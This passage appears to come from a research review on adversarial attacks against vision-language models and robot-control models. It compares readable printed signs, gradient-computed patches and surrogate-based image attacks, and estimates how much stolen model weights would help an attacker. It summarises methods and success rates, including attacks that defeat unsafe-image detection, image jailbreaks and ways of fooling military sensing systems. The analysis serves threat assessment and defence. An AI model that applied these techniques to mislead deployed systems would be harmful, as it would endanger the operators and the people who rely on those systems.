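A readable sign that Burbano and colleagues refined using a model's weights worked about as well as the signs they had found by trial and error. A computed patch did much worse. Gradients have a clearer advantage when the attacker can change a whole image file, or when the target model directly outputs a robot's movements. For image files, the attacker often doesn't need the target's own weights, because attacks prepared on open models now mislead leading closed models in about half of trials or more.

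### Tuning a sign with the model's weights

CHAI's main search used only the target's answers. In an appendix, Burbano and colleagues tried the white-box alternative on InternVL, the open model from their main tests. They kept the wording fixed and let gradients adjust ten numbers, six for the colours of the letters and background and four for the sign's size, angle and position. The search minimised

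−log P(target word | picture with the sign, prompt),

which falls as the model gives the attacker's answer a higher probability. They report "essentially the same performance" as with the black-box search.

The comparison is reported without a table of results or the names of the tasks tested, so it is hard to judge how much the finding means. In the vehicle search, black-box signs had already succeeded on 92.5% of the pictures used to prepare them, which left little room for gradients to improve on them. In the driving task the figure was about 55%, so finding that gradients did no better there would be more informative.

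The finding is still plausible, because exact gradients save the most work when there are many numbers to adjust. For a sign with only ten such numbers, an attacker who can query the target and see its scores could estimate the gradient with ten extra queries per step, and so get nearly the same information without the model's weights.

The experiment did not test whether gradients can find better wording, which usually mattered more than colour in CHAI's other tests. Gradients can guide small changes in colour, but one word can't turn gradually into another. A method called GCG handles this by using gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then testing them. Researchers have used GCG to write text prompts that make language models ignore their safety training, but Burbano and colleagues did not apply it to signs.

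### A computed patch in place of a sign

The same team also replaced the sign with an adversarial patch in the drone-landing task. They used the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model to compute one pattern meant to work across many simulated pictures. Without the patch, the model never chose the attacker's roof. With a patch covering 5.5% of the picture, enough to hide most of the landing area, it chose that roof 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% raised this to 40%, but a pattern that large would attract attention in a real scene.

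CHAI's signs succeeded on 66% to 73% of the landing pictures used to prepare them, but they were tested against GPT-4o and InternVL. The patch was tested against a different model, so the gap between the patch and the signs can't be attributed to the attack method alone. The comparison covers one task and one small model, and it includes no blank patch of the same size. A patch that hides 64% of a scene might change the answer just by covering the people on a roof.

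The comparison also used a weak patch method. The landing prompt asks the model to identify the buildings, compare the obstacles on their roofs and then choose one. Burbano and colleagues computed the patch to produce the final choice, ignoring the reasoning before it. They suggest that this reasoning made the model harder to mislead with a patch, whereas a readable sign gives the model information to use in its reasoning. A patch computed to change the reasoning as well might do better. The result is evidence against one simple kind of patch, and weaker evidence of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

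### Stickers against pixel changes on CLIP

Gradients did better in an older comparison. In March 2021, a few days after OpenAI published the iPod example, Fort tested whether small computed pixel changes could override a written label. Fort wrote category names by hand, scanned them and pasted them onto small photographs, so the test was digital. In a typical example, CLIP recognised a bird, changed its answer to "deer" when Fort added a sticker with that word, and changed it again to "automobile" after an attack on the pixels. The pixel changes were hard to see without subtracting one picture from the other.

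Pixel changes could still move a picture into another category when it carried a true label. Fort also alternated the two attacks, adding a "truck" sticker to a picture of a cat, changing the pixels towards "dog", then adding another "truck" sticker, and so on. CLIP tended to choose the category targeted by the most recent attack.

The result depended on which pixels Fort allowed to change. In one example, CLIP gave "automobile" a probability of 98% when the whole picture could change and 96% when only the area outside the sticker could. When Fort confined the changes to the sticker, the attack often failed, even though each pixel could change by as much as before. In one of these failures, the altered sticker became harder for CLIP to read, and the probability of the true answer, "bird", rose.

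The confined version is closest to what someone with a printed sign can do, and there the readable word usually had a stronger effect than the computed change. The altered sticker also failed when Fort moved it to new pictures, whereas an ordinary label keeps much of its effect on different objects. These are a handful of examples from one model, and Fort gives no success rates for the comparison. The post shows that computed pixels are more effective than text when the attacker controls the image file, and suggests that text is more effective when the attacker controls only a small part of the scene.

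### Models that output robot actions

The strongest evidence for computed patterns in robotics comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Iranmanesh and Liu summarise several attacks on these models. Tex3D, which computes surface textures for three-dimensional objects, caused failure rates of up to 96.7%. In another study, adversarial patches reduced task success to zero, and an attack called FreezeVLA left robots persistently unresponsive.

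Iranmanesh and Liu suggest that this vulnerability arises because a vision-language-action model handles perception, planning and movement in one network, whereas older robots use separate programs. In a single network, a disturbance in the image can affect the motors directly. In the landing task, by contrast, the patch could affect the choice of roof only if its effect lasted through several sentences of reasoning.

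These rates count failed tasks, and making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular. A robot has to make a long series of correct movements to finish a task, and a disturbance at any point can ruin it. The stickers in Iranmanesh and Liu's own simulation were meant to make the robot pick up the wrong item, which is harder. The summary also gives no failure rates without an attack and doesn't separate simulated from physical trials.

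Signs might affect these models too, since OpenVLA, one of the best known, uses a SigLIP image encoder, and SCAM's handwritten notes misled SigLIP models. The size of the gradients' advantage is unknown without a test of signs and computed textures on the same robot model. But the computed textures caused near-total failure, a far stronger effect than the landing patch achieved, so that patch is a poor guide to what gradients can do in robotics generally.

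### Exact gradients on the image encoder alone

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), working with the defence and technology company Thales, attacked four small open models using gradients through the image encoder alone. The attacks needed only the encoder's weights, which made up between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. The attacks changed image files to move the encoder's output either towards that of a chosen target picture or away from that of the original.

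The tests paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with target pictures. A language model judged whether the attacked model's one-sentence description matched the target or, in the second case, no longer matched the original. The percentages in the column headings are the largest allowed change to a pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Model | Chosen description, 5% change | Chosen description, 10% change | Chosen description, 20% change | Any wrong description, 5% change |
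|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The attacks easily made a model give some wrong description, but they made it describe a particular unrelated picture less than half the time, even with the exact encoder weights. On Phi-3.5-Vision this almost never worked, and larger pixel changes did not help. In one successful case, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance.

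The gap between the two goals also matters for the robot results, where any failure counted, and for the comparison with signs, on which an attacker can write the specific error they want.

Attackers with access to a model's weights could exceed the low success rates reported for chosen descriptions. Zini and colleagues used a simple method with 50 steps and never computed gradients through the language model. Attackers using better methods have since reported higher success on much stronger models without any access to the target, though with different pictures and judging rules.

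### Attacks prepared on open models

These newer attacks use open encoders as surrogates. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as a busy market, and makes small changes to an unrelated photograph until the surrogates give the two similar vectors. In outline, the attacker looks for pixel changes δ that maximise

(1/M) Σ_j cos( f_j(x + δ), f_j(t) ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε,

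where f_1 to f_M are the surrogates, x is the original photograph and t is the target picture. If the closed model's encoder represents pictures in a similar way, it should describe the altered photograph as a market too. The usual limit is 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 6% of the range.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack, M-Attack-V2, on six closed models. (They are a different team from the Zhao, Hu and colleagues who tested coloured light.) They prepared the pictures using four open CLIP models, without gradients from any target. In a second version, they added two other open models, a small generative one and an encoder trained without captions.

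| Target model | Four surrogates, 100 pictures | Six surrogates, 100 pictures | Four surrogates, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 99% | 97% |

AttackVLM, an older surrogate attack, succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Later attacks succeeded more often because they made better use of open models. For example, two overlapping crops of a picture can produce almost unrelated gradients, because a vision transformer divides each crop into patches differently. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from several crops and keeps the direction they share.

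The success rates depend on a lenient measure. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the target's reply matches the chosen picture, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. When Zhao and colleagues counted only replies that contained all the keywords people had assigned to the chosen picture, the rates for the four-surrogate attack were 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many successes were therefore only partial matches. The rate for GPT-6 Luna was 76% in the main test but 58% elsewhere in the paper with the same limit on pixel changes, so the results also vary between runs.

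A smaller limit weakened the attack. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, it succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures for the three GPT-6 models, and with a limit of 4, on no more than 20%. The changes were fairly hard to see even at 16 levels. People who knew that some pictures had been altered identified only 42% of the altered ones and correctly accepted 98% of the originals.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a stricter threshold of 0.5. Its attack, O-Attack, used three open CLIP models as surrogates and took about four minutes per picture on one consumer graphics card. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading models, some of them open, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5% on the same test. On six of the ten models, O-Attack averaged 81.4% with all three surrogates and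 still averaged 60.0% with one.

Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the target models. Against GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of pictures when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at high effort. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected a suspicious area and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's picture. The model can reason only from the encoder's output, which the attack has already changed.

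O-Attack also works in a setting where an attacker could realistically alter the image file. Nie and colleagues asked models to detect unsafe images, as a website might when users upload pictures. The attack lowered the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Querying the target may add little once the surrogates are good. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of a picture, recorded how a model's description changed, and concentrated their pixel changes on the areas that affected it most. The targets were the closed models GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all the gradients came from surrogates. The attack succeeded up to 93% of the time when the descriptions came from an open model and the target was never queried, and up to 97% when they came from the target itself.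 These are maximum rates, so the average benefit of querying could be larger or smaller than four points.

An attacker without a closed model's weights can often make it describe the wrong scene by altering an image file. Access to the exact weights might still help against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on which the four-surrogate attack failed nearly half the time. It could also help an attacker produce a complete match instead of a partial one, or change the image less. None of these studies ran the same attack on a leading closed model with that model's own gradients, so the size of this benefit is unmeasured.

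### From an image file to a printed object

An attacker who controls only the scene can't apply these attacks directly, because they change nearly every part of the picture, including areas such as the sky, and are computed for one exact photograph. The attacker could print an altered picture and hang it in view, but it would fill only part of the camera's image, and the camera would record it with different lighting, blur and perspective.

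Zhao and colleagues tested how well M-Attack-V2's changes to pictures survive processing. After JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded on 97% of pictures for GPT-4o, 68% for Claude 3.7 and 82% for Gemini 2.5. When an image generator partly redrew each picture to remove the attack, the rates fell to 72%, 20% and 56%. Heavier redrawing reduced them to between 6% and 8%. The changes can therefore survive mild processing, and heavy processing can remove them, but neither treatment tests whether they survive being printed and photographed.

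Zini and colleagues describe an earlier attack on autonomous driving that used gradients through a whole multimodal model and changed the vehicle's trajectory in 70% of physical trials. The traffic-sign patches that researchers computed on public detectors mostly failed on commercial cars. A printed pattern may tolerate little difference between the model it was computed on and the one it attacks, which would make the target's own weights more useful. But the two tests also differ in the systems attacked, the attackers' goals and whether the cars remembered signs, so comparing them can't establish this.

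Readable signs have an advantage here because their effect depends on staying legible, not on exact pixel values. A printed pattern has to preserve whatever detail its effect depends on. CHAI found its signs without using any model weights, and the printed signs worked in front of a real camera.

### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Earlier research seemed to show that image attacks on generative models do not transfer between models. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. independently tested image jailbreaks, which are images computed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The images worked on the models used to compute them but hardly ever on others, even when Schaeffer et al. computed them using eight models.

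*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal vectors. Two models can give the same answers while arranging their internal information differently. Suppose both turn a picture into the numbers a and b, and both output a. The first model stores them as (a, b) and outputs the first number, and the second stores them as (b, a) and outputs the second. Changing the picture so that a rises by 1 raises both outputs by 1. Adding 1 directly to the first stored number raises only the first model's output, because the second model stores b there.

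The general version starts with a model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the internal vector for input x and w is the set of weights that reads it. A second model has the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the models give the same output for every input, including any altered one. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation or reflection and the attacker has chosen the best δ of a given size for the first model, the second model's output is as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. The average size of the effect, compared with that on the first model, is about

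√(2 / πH),

where H is the number of values in the vector. With 4,096 values, a common length in language models, the effect is about 1.2% as large.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the prediction on real networks. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Attacks on the pictures transferred between classifiers, but attacks on the internal layers mostly did not. Some attacks on the first layer did transfer, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that point.

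Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in generative vision-language models. They used GCG to compute text jailbreaks on two open models at a time, then tested them without images on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, whereas the earlier image jailbreaks had barely transferred to any model. They therefore consider images closer to internal changes than to ordinary input, at least in models that attach an image encoder to an existing language model. The connecting layer turns an image into vectors that differ greatly from one model to another. When they bypassed this layer and altered the vectors behind it directly, the attacks did transfer, but an attacker who can only supply an image cannot do this.

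The success of M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack may be consistent with this account, because their aim differs from a jailbreak's. A jailbreak has to make a language model write particular forbidden text, so it can exploit details of one model's connecting layer. M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack only make one picture resemble another, and encoders trained on similar data tend to represent the same pictures as similar. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of the encoders in two open generative models arranged 1,000 pictures much as CLIP's later layers did. Their measure ignores rotations of the vectors, which is appropriate because the altered pixels pass through each model's own encoder. They couldn't inspect the closed models in this way, so for those models the explanation rests on the attacks' success.

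A sign can work on two models that share no internal arrangement, as long as both can read it. This fits Ling and colleagues' success with commands they had prepared on other models. Gupta and colleagues did not test text inside pictures, so applying their theory to signs extends it. They also warn that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their measures of similarity may not be enough to predict transfer.

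Under their theory, internal attacks should still transfer between models descended from the same original. Gupta and colleagues made 12 further versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by training it on three datasets and saving it at four points in each run. They then computed soft prompts, which are sets of vectors fed directly into a language model in place of words. Soft prompts had mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose internal vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Between versions of the same model, the similarity was above 0.9, and many of the attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were computed for. An attacker who has one version of a model may therefore be able to prepare attacks for its later versions, including kinds that do not transfer from unrelated open models.

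## How much do stolen weights add for an adversary who controls the scene?

Stolen weights probably add little for an adversary who can query the target model and put a readable sign in front of its camera. They could add much more for an adversary who cannot query the model, has to avoid anything that looks like a message, or faces a defence that blocks text. No published experiment has measured how much stolen weights help against a leading vision-language model, so any estimate has to combine simple arithmetic with partial evidence.

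### Defining the added value

The added value of the weights is the attacker's best success rate with them minus the best success rate without them:

V = S_with − S_without.

Both rates must refer to the same goal, scene and risk of discovery. For example, a pattern that fills most of the view may succeed more often than a small sign only because the attacker accepted a greater risk of discovery.

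V can't be negative, because an attacker with the weights can still use the best sign found without them. It also can't exceed 100% − S_without.

Stolen weights give the attacker exact gradients and unlimited private trials. An attacker who can already query the target freely gains mainly the gradients, so the theft can be much more useful to one who can't.

### A sign that usually works and a label that rarely does

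With Burbano and colleagues' printed signs in the scene, GPT-4o output a command for the small car to proceed in 92.50% or 87.76% of trials, depending on the sign's position. A perfect attack could therefore add only 7.5 or 12.2 percentage points.

An attacker with several chances could gain as much by trying again as by stealing the weights. If each attempt succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Failures may not be independent, though, because the same glare or camera angle could defeat both signs. The 10-point limit assumes the attacker has the access that Burbano and colleagues had, including queries to GPT-4o.

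Stolen weights could improve far more on a plain label. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer for 3.18% of SCAM's handwritten notes, so a perfect attack would add almost 97 points. But SCAM's photographers didn't look for effective words, and V depends on the best attack available without weights. GPT-4.1 mini resisted nearly all of SCAM's notes but was wrong on almost half of SELF, which has harder questions and misleading text written by a model. So an attacker without weights can probably find text that works much better than a random word.

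No evidence shows that stolen weights would let an attacker succeed where printed labels fail. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't use them to compute a sign or a patch. A low success rate for labels might mean that the attacker needs a better method, or that the model is hard to mislead with any printed object.

### A direct measurement on a small classifier

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, measured how much different kinds of knowledge help an attacker. The target was a simple image classifier with 73% accuracy on ordinary pictures. An attacker without its weights trained a substitute model, used it to compute pixel changes, and relied on those changes to fool the target too.

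| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The target's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The weights added 10 points for an attacker who otherwise knew nothing about the model, but only 2 points for one who had the training data and the architecture (the layout of the network's layers). Even the least informed attack brought the classifier's score close to that of random guessing, which would be about 10% because the pictures came from ten categories.

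Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case. Their attacker could change the whole image file and counted any error as a success, so the figures are weak evidence about attacks that use printed objects or try to cause a specific error.

In a second experiment, full knowledge of the target was much less useful outdoors. Zhang and colleagues computed patches using complete knowledge of three object detectors, and in digital tests the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. They then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that hiding an object from surveillance at realistic distances would take patches at least as large as football fields.

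Hiding a vehicle is even harder on video. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. Readable signs also work only within a limited distance, as Ling and colleagues' vehicle tests showed, and stolen weights can't restore detail the camera doesn't record.

### Why weights might add little

Most research on computed attacks assumes that the attacker starts with a given picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original to people, and found no compelling example. For example, people who stream a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen because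 their viewers don't mind, and spammers can create an image from scratch.

Other researchers had computed stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues, who use this as their main example, point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. For an attacker who only wants cars to miss the sign, S_without is already close to 100%, so the stolen weights add almost nothing.

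A crude change can also fool a model trained to resist computed ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly placed lines across handwritten digits and tested them on a classifier trained to withstand small pixel changes. They needed a median of six queries to cause an error, and they did not use the model's weights or training data.

The stop-sign argument is weaker when the attacker wants a specific error, because knocking over a sign can't make a drone follow one particular civilian car. CHAI's vehicle search showed that text on the car can do this, so a conspicuous attack can cause a specific error without stolen weights.

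*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from practice that attackers use simple tactics. The slides for the conference talk (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describe a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, that found no real incident involving gradients. The researchers also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently. In July 2022 alone, these included roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at some of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

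Skill can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the winner may have saved queries by spending more time. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that estimates of the resources an attack requires should include this human effort. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in money.

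This is good evidence about what attackers have done, but weaker evidence about what someone who stole the weights would do, because most attackers have never had the weights of the system they wanted to fool. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, gives this lack of access as a reason why gradient attacks are impractical. Theft would remove that obstacle. A successful computed attack might also go unrecognised and never reach an incident database. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

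A thief may also have better options than a sign or a patch. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for someone with access to a system, ordinary cyber attacks on its AI components are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder in the network that runs a robot might replace the robot's camera images or commands. Someone who steals the weights from the model's developer doesn't gain these options, because that theft gives no access to the robot's network.

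### Why weights might add much

The best-supported benefit of having the weights is that an attacker can test signs privately. Burbano and colleagues refined CHAI's signs through queries, and against GPT-4o those signs did better than SceneTAP's untested ones by 66.5 points in the drone-landing task and 15 points in the vehicle search. An attacker who could not otherwise query the model could run the same trials on a private copy, and might make similar gains without computing any gradients.

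A better method without queries would make those gains smaller. The commands that Ling and colleagues prepared on other models often worked, at least by their lenient measure, so a good surrogate can provide some of the benefit of having the weights.

Querying the real system may also expose the attacker, a risk that testing on a private copy avoids. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after a single prohibited upload. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook whose first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries.

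Trials on a private copy are also cheap. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, another RAND report, estimated that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. If an attacker tests 100 signs on 20 photographs each and every trial uses 2,000 tokens, the full test uses 4 million tokens and costs less than $20. The attacker would also need suitable hardware, since the weights of such models can take up terabytes.

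Stolen weights could add even more where people would notice a sign. A written order to a machine might be useless at a guarded gate, so S_without would be lower for any attack that must go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable change can give the attacker deniability or work for longer before anyone discovers it. Weights might help the attacker find such a change, but the published evidence comes mostly from altered image files. Attackers without weights can also make inconspicuous changes, such as adding the logos that Qraitem and colleagues found by search.

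Defences against text could also make weights more valuable. Suppose a sign succeeds 90% of the time, but only 20% once the operator masks all text. If no other attack without weights does better, the most weights could add rises from 10 percentage points to 80. A wordless pattern computed from the weights might pass the text detector, although nobody has shown that it would work on a masked scene.

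Access to a model has helped researchers defeat other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some had only made gradients hard to use, without removing the underlying weakness. Gilmer and colleagues add that a defender can train a model to handle a fixed attack by collecting examples of it, whereas an attack computed from the defender's own model changes when the model does. But the defences in the 2018 study targeted small digital changes, and a text detector may be a separate program whose weights the thief does not have.

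Precision is a weaker argument for weights, because an attacker can already use text to name the wrong object or action. The main exception is a model that outputs robot movements directly. A sign can name an object for the robot to pick up, but it is hard to specify the exact path of the arm in words. Gradients could help an attacker induce such a path, although the high failure rates reported for these models mostly count any failed task, whether or not the arm moved as the attacker intended.

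### What the weights leave unknown

Stolen weights do not include the operator's system prompt, and a small difference in the prompt can matter. The chatbots in Ling and colleagues' trial ignored commands that used the wrong name. A thief could test each sign with many possible prompts and keep a sign that works with most of them, but could not be sure that the real prompt was similar to the ones tested.

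The operator may also have trained the model further since the theft. The stolen copy could still be useful, since Gupta and colleagues found that many internal attacks transferred between versions of the same model. Replacing the model would probably help more than further training against attacks that rely on its exact weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence against weight theft that they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. If someone steals the deployed model's weights, the defender switches to another. But each model is weaker because it learns from less data. With three models, accuracy under an attack made without the target's weights fell to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The single model scored 8% when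 the attacker had its weights, so splitting the data lost most of the accuracy gained by keeping the weights secret.

The rest of the system can matter more than the model. A thief may not know the camera's position, its resolution or how the software crops and compresses the images. Other sensors and people may also catch a mistake. The chance of a successful attack on the whole system is

P = p_model × p_sensors × p_people,

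where each factor is the chance of getting past that check after passing the earlier ones. Suppose the sensors miss 20% of the model's errors and people miss half of the rest. If weights raised the attack's success against the model from 90% to 100%, its overall success would rise only from 9% to 10%.

In the military scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, human reviewers are more likely to catch a false detection than a missed target. They can look at only a small share of the incoming data, so they check the objects the AI has detected. They might notice a civilian vehicle that the AI had labelled as a target, but if an attack hid a real target, they would have no detection to check.

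Other sensors can also be attacked without stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors that appear as bright spots in radar images. Placing one at the centre of each vehicle lowered a radar detector's score from 57% to 32%, while placing them randomly in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors restored its score to 56%. The bright spots could also lead an operator to send a camera.

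### Which models defence agencies use, and who can query them

Public sources show more clearly which companies supply the US military than which images their models examine. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to help the Pentagon develop AI workflows for national security missions. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in the Pentagon's AI portal in August 2026.

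The military also has models that differ from the public ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the early deployment of "military-tuned" frontier models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Tests on the public version may therefore be a poor guide to the military one. However, a low refusal rate does not by itself make a model more likely to obey a sign, because refusing a user's request is different from disregarding text in a scene.

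Other systems analyse military data on a large scale. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The US Navy has also contracted Vantor, a company that grew out of the satellite-imagery firm Maxar. *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan to use Vantor's AI to identify ships that try to avoid tracking.

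| System | What is publicly documented | Could an outsider query it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the Pentagon's portal | Available through the portal since August 2026 or earlier | The public versions, but not the military portal |
| Military-tuned frontier models | Early deployments by September 2026 | Probably not, though related public models may exist |
| Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 users | No known public access |
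| Vantor's ship identification | A US Navy contract | No known public access to the Navy's system |

The public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accept images, so an outsider can test signs on them. Those tests would be most useful if the military versions and their instructions were similar to the public ones. Stolen weights would therefore probably add less against the portal's models than against a military-tuned model with no similar public version.

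None of this shows that a vision-language model selects targets or steers a weapon. The Maven user count covers a whole software system and does not show which kinds of model process its images. ChatGPT being available in a portal is not evidence that analysts give it surveillance footage. A specialised ship detector might not respond to written words, and then results from SCAM or CHAI would not apply to it.

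Stolen weights can also lose value when an operator changes supplier. In September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October. After that move, private trials on a stolen Anthropic model would no longer test the deployed system. Physical signs that had already worked on the stolen model might still work on the new one, since readable text often affects several models.

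### What this means for security priorities

Securing a model's weights does not protect a machine from adversarial signs, and RAND's framework for weight security is not meant to. Nevo and colleagues limit the framework to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and identify 38 ways to steal them, from password cracking to bribery. They exclude malicious prompts unless the prompts make a system run code, because other prompts are less likely to be part of a theft. They consider the misuse of public interfaces and the protection of a model's integrity important but outside the report's scope. The report therefore does not estimate how much stolen weights would help an adversary attack a deployed robot.

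*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends the framework to the techniques used to build models. It lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain them and again focuses on theft and leaks. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment, knowing the training data and architecture helped the attacker almost as much as having the weights, which is one reason to protect this wider set of secrets.

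General cybersecurity has the same limit. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. That is reasonable for attacks that begin with an intrusion, but a printed sign doesn't require one. CSET's *Hacking AI*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's system.

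Weights are still worth protecting even though a sign can fool the model. Nevo and colleagues stress that a thief could run the model without restrictions or monitoring, which matters for many kinds of misuse that don't involve cameras. Replacing a sign with a computed attack is only one possible use of the weights, and perhaps a minor one. The thief would also gain something expensive to produce. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

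Different organisations also often handle the two problems. A model's developer can guard the weights, but the company or agency that runs the robot decides which cameras, sensors and human checks it has. The operator needs to test the complete robot with printed signs, which doesn't require the weights. An operator who masks text should also test wordless patterns, since an attacker with the weights would have more reason to use them.

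Zhang and colleagues recommend support teams that can quickly detect and respond to attacks on military AI. They compare this to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side had to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device and replace it quickly. If a model's weights were stolen, such a team could replace the model to make the thief's private trials less useful. It would still have to test the replacement with the signs that had misled the old model.
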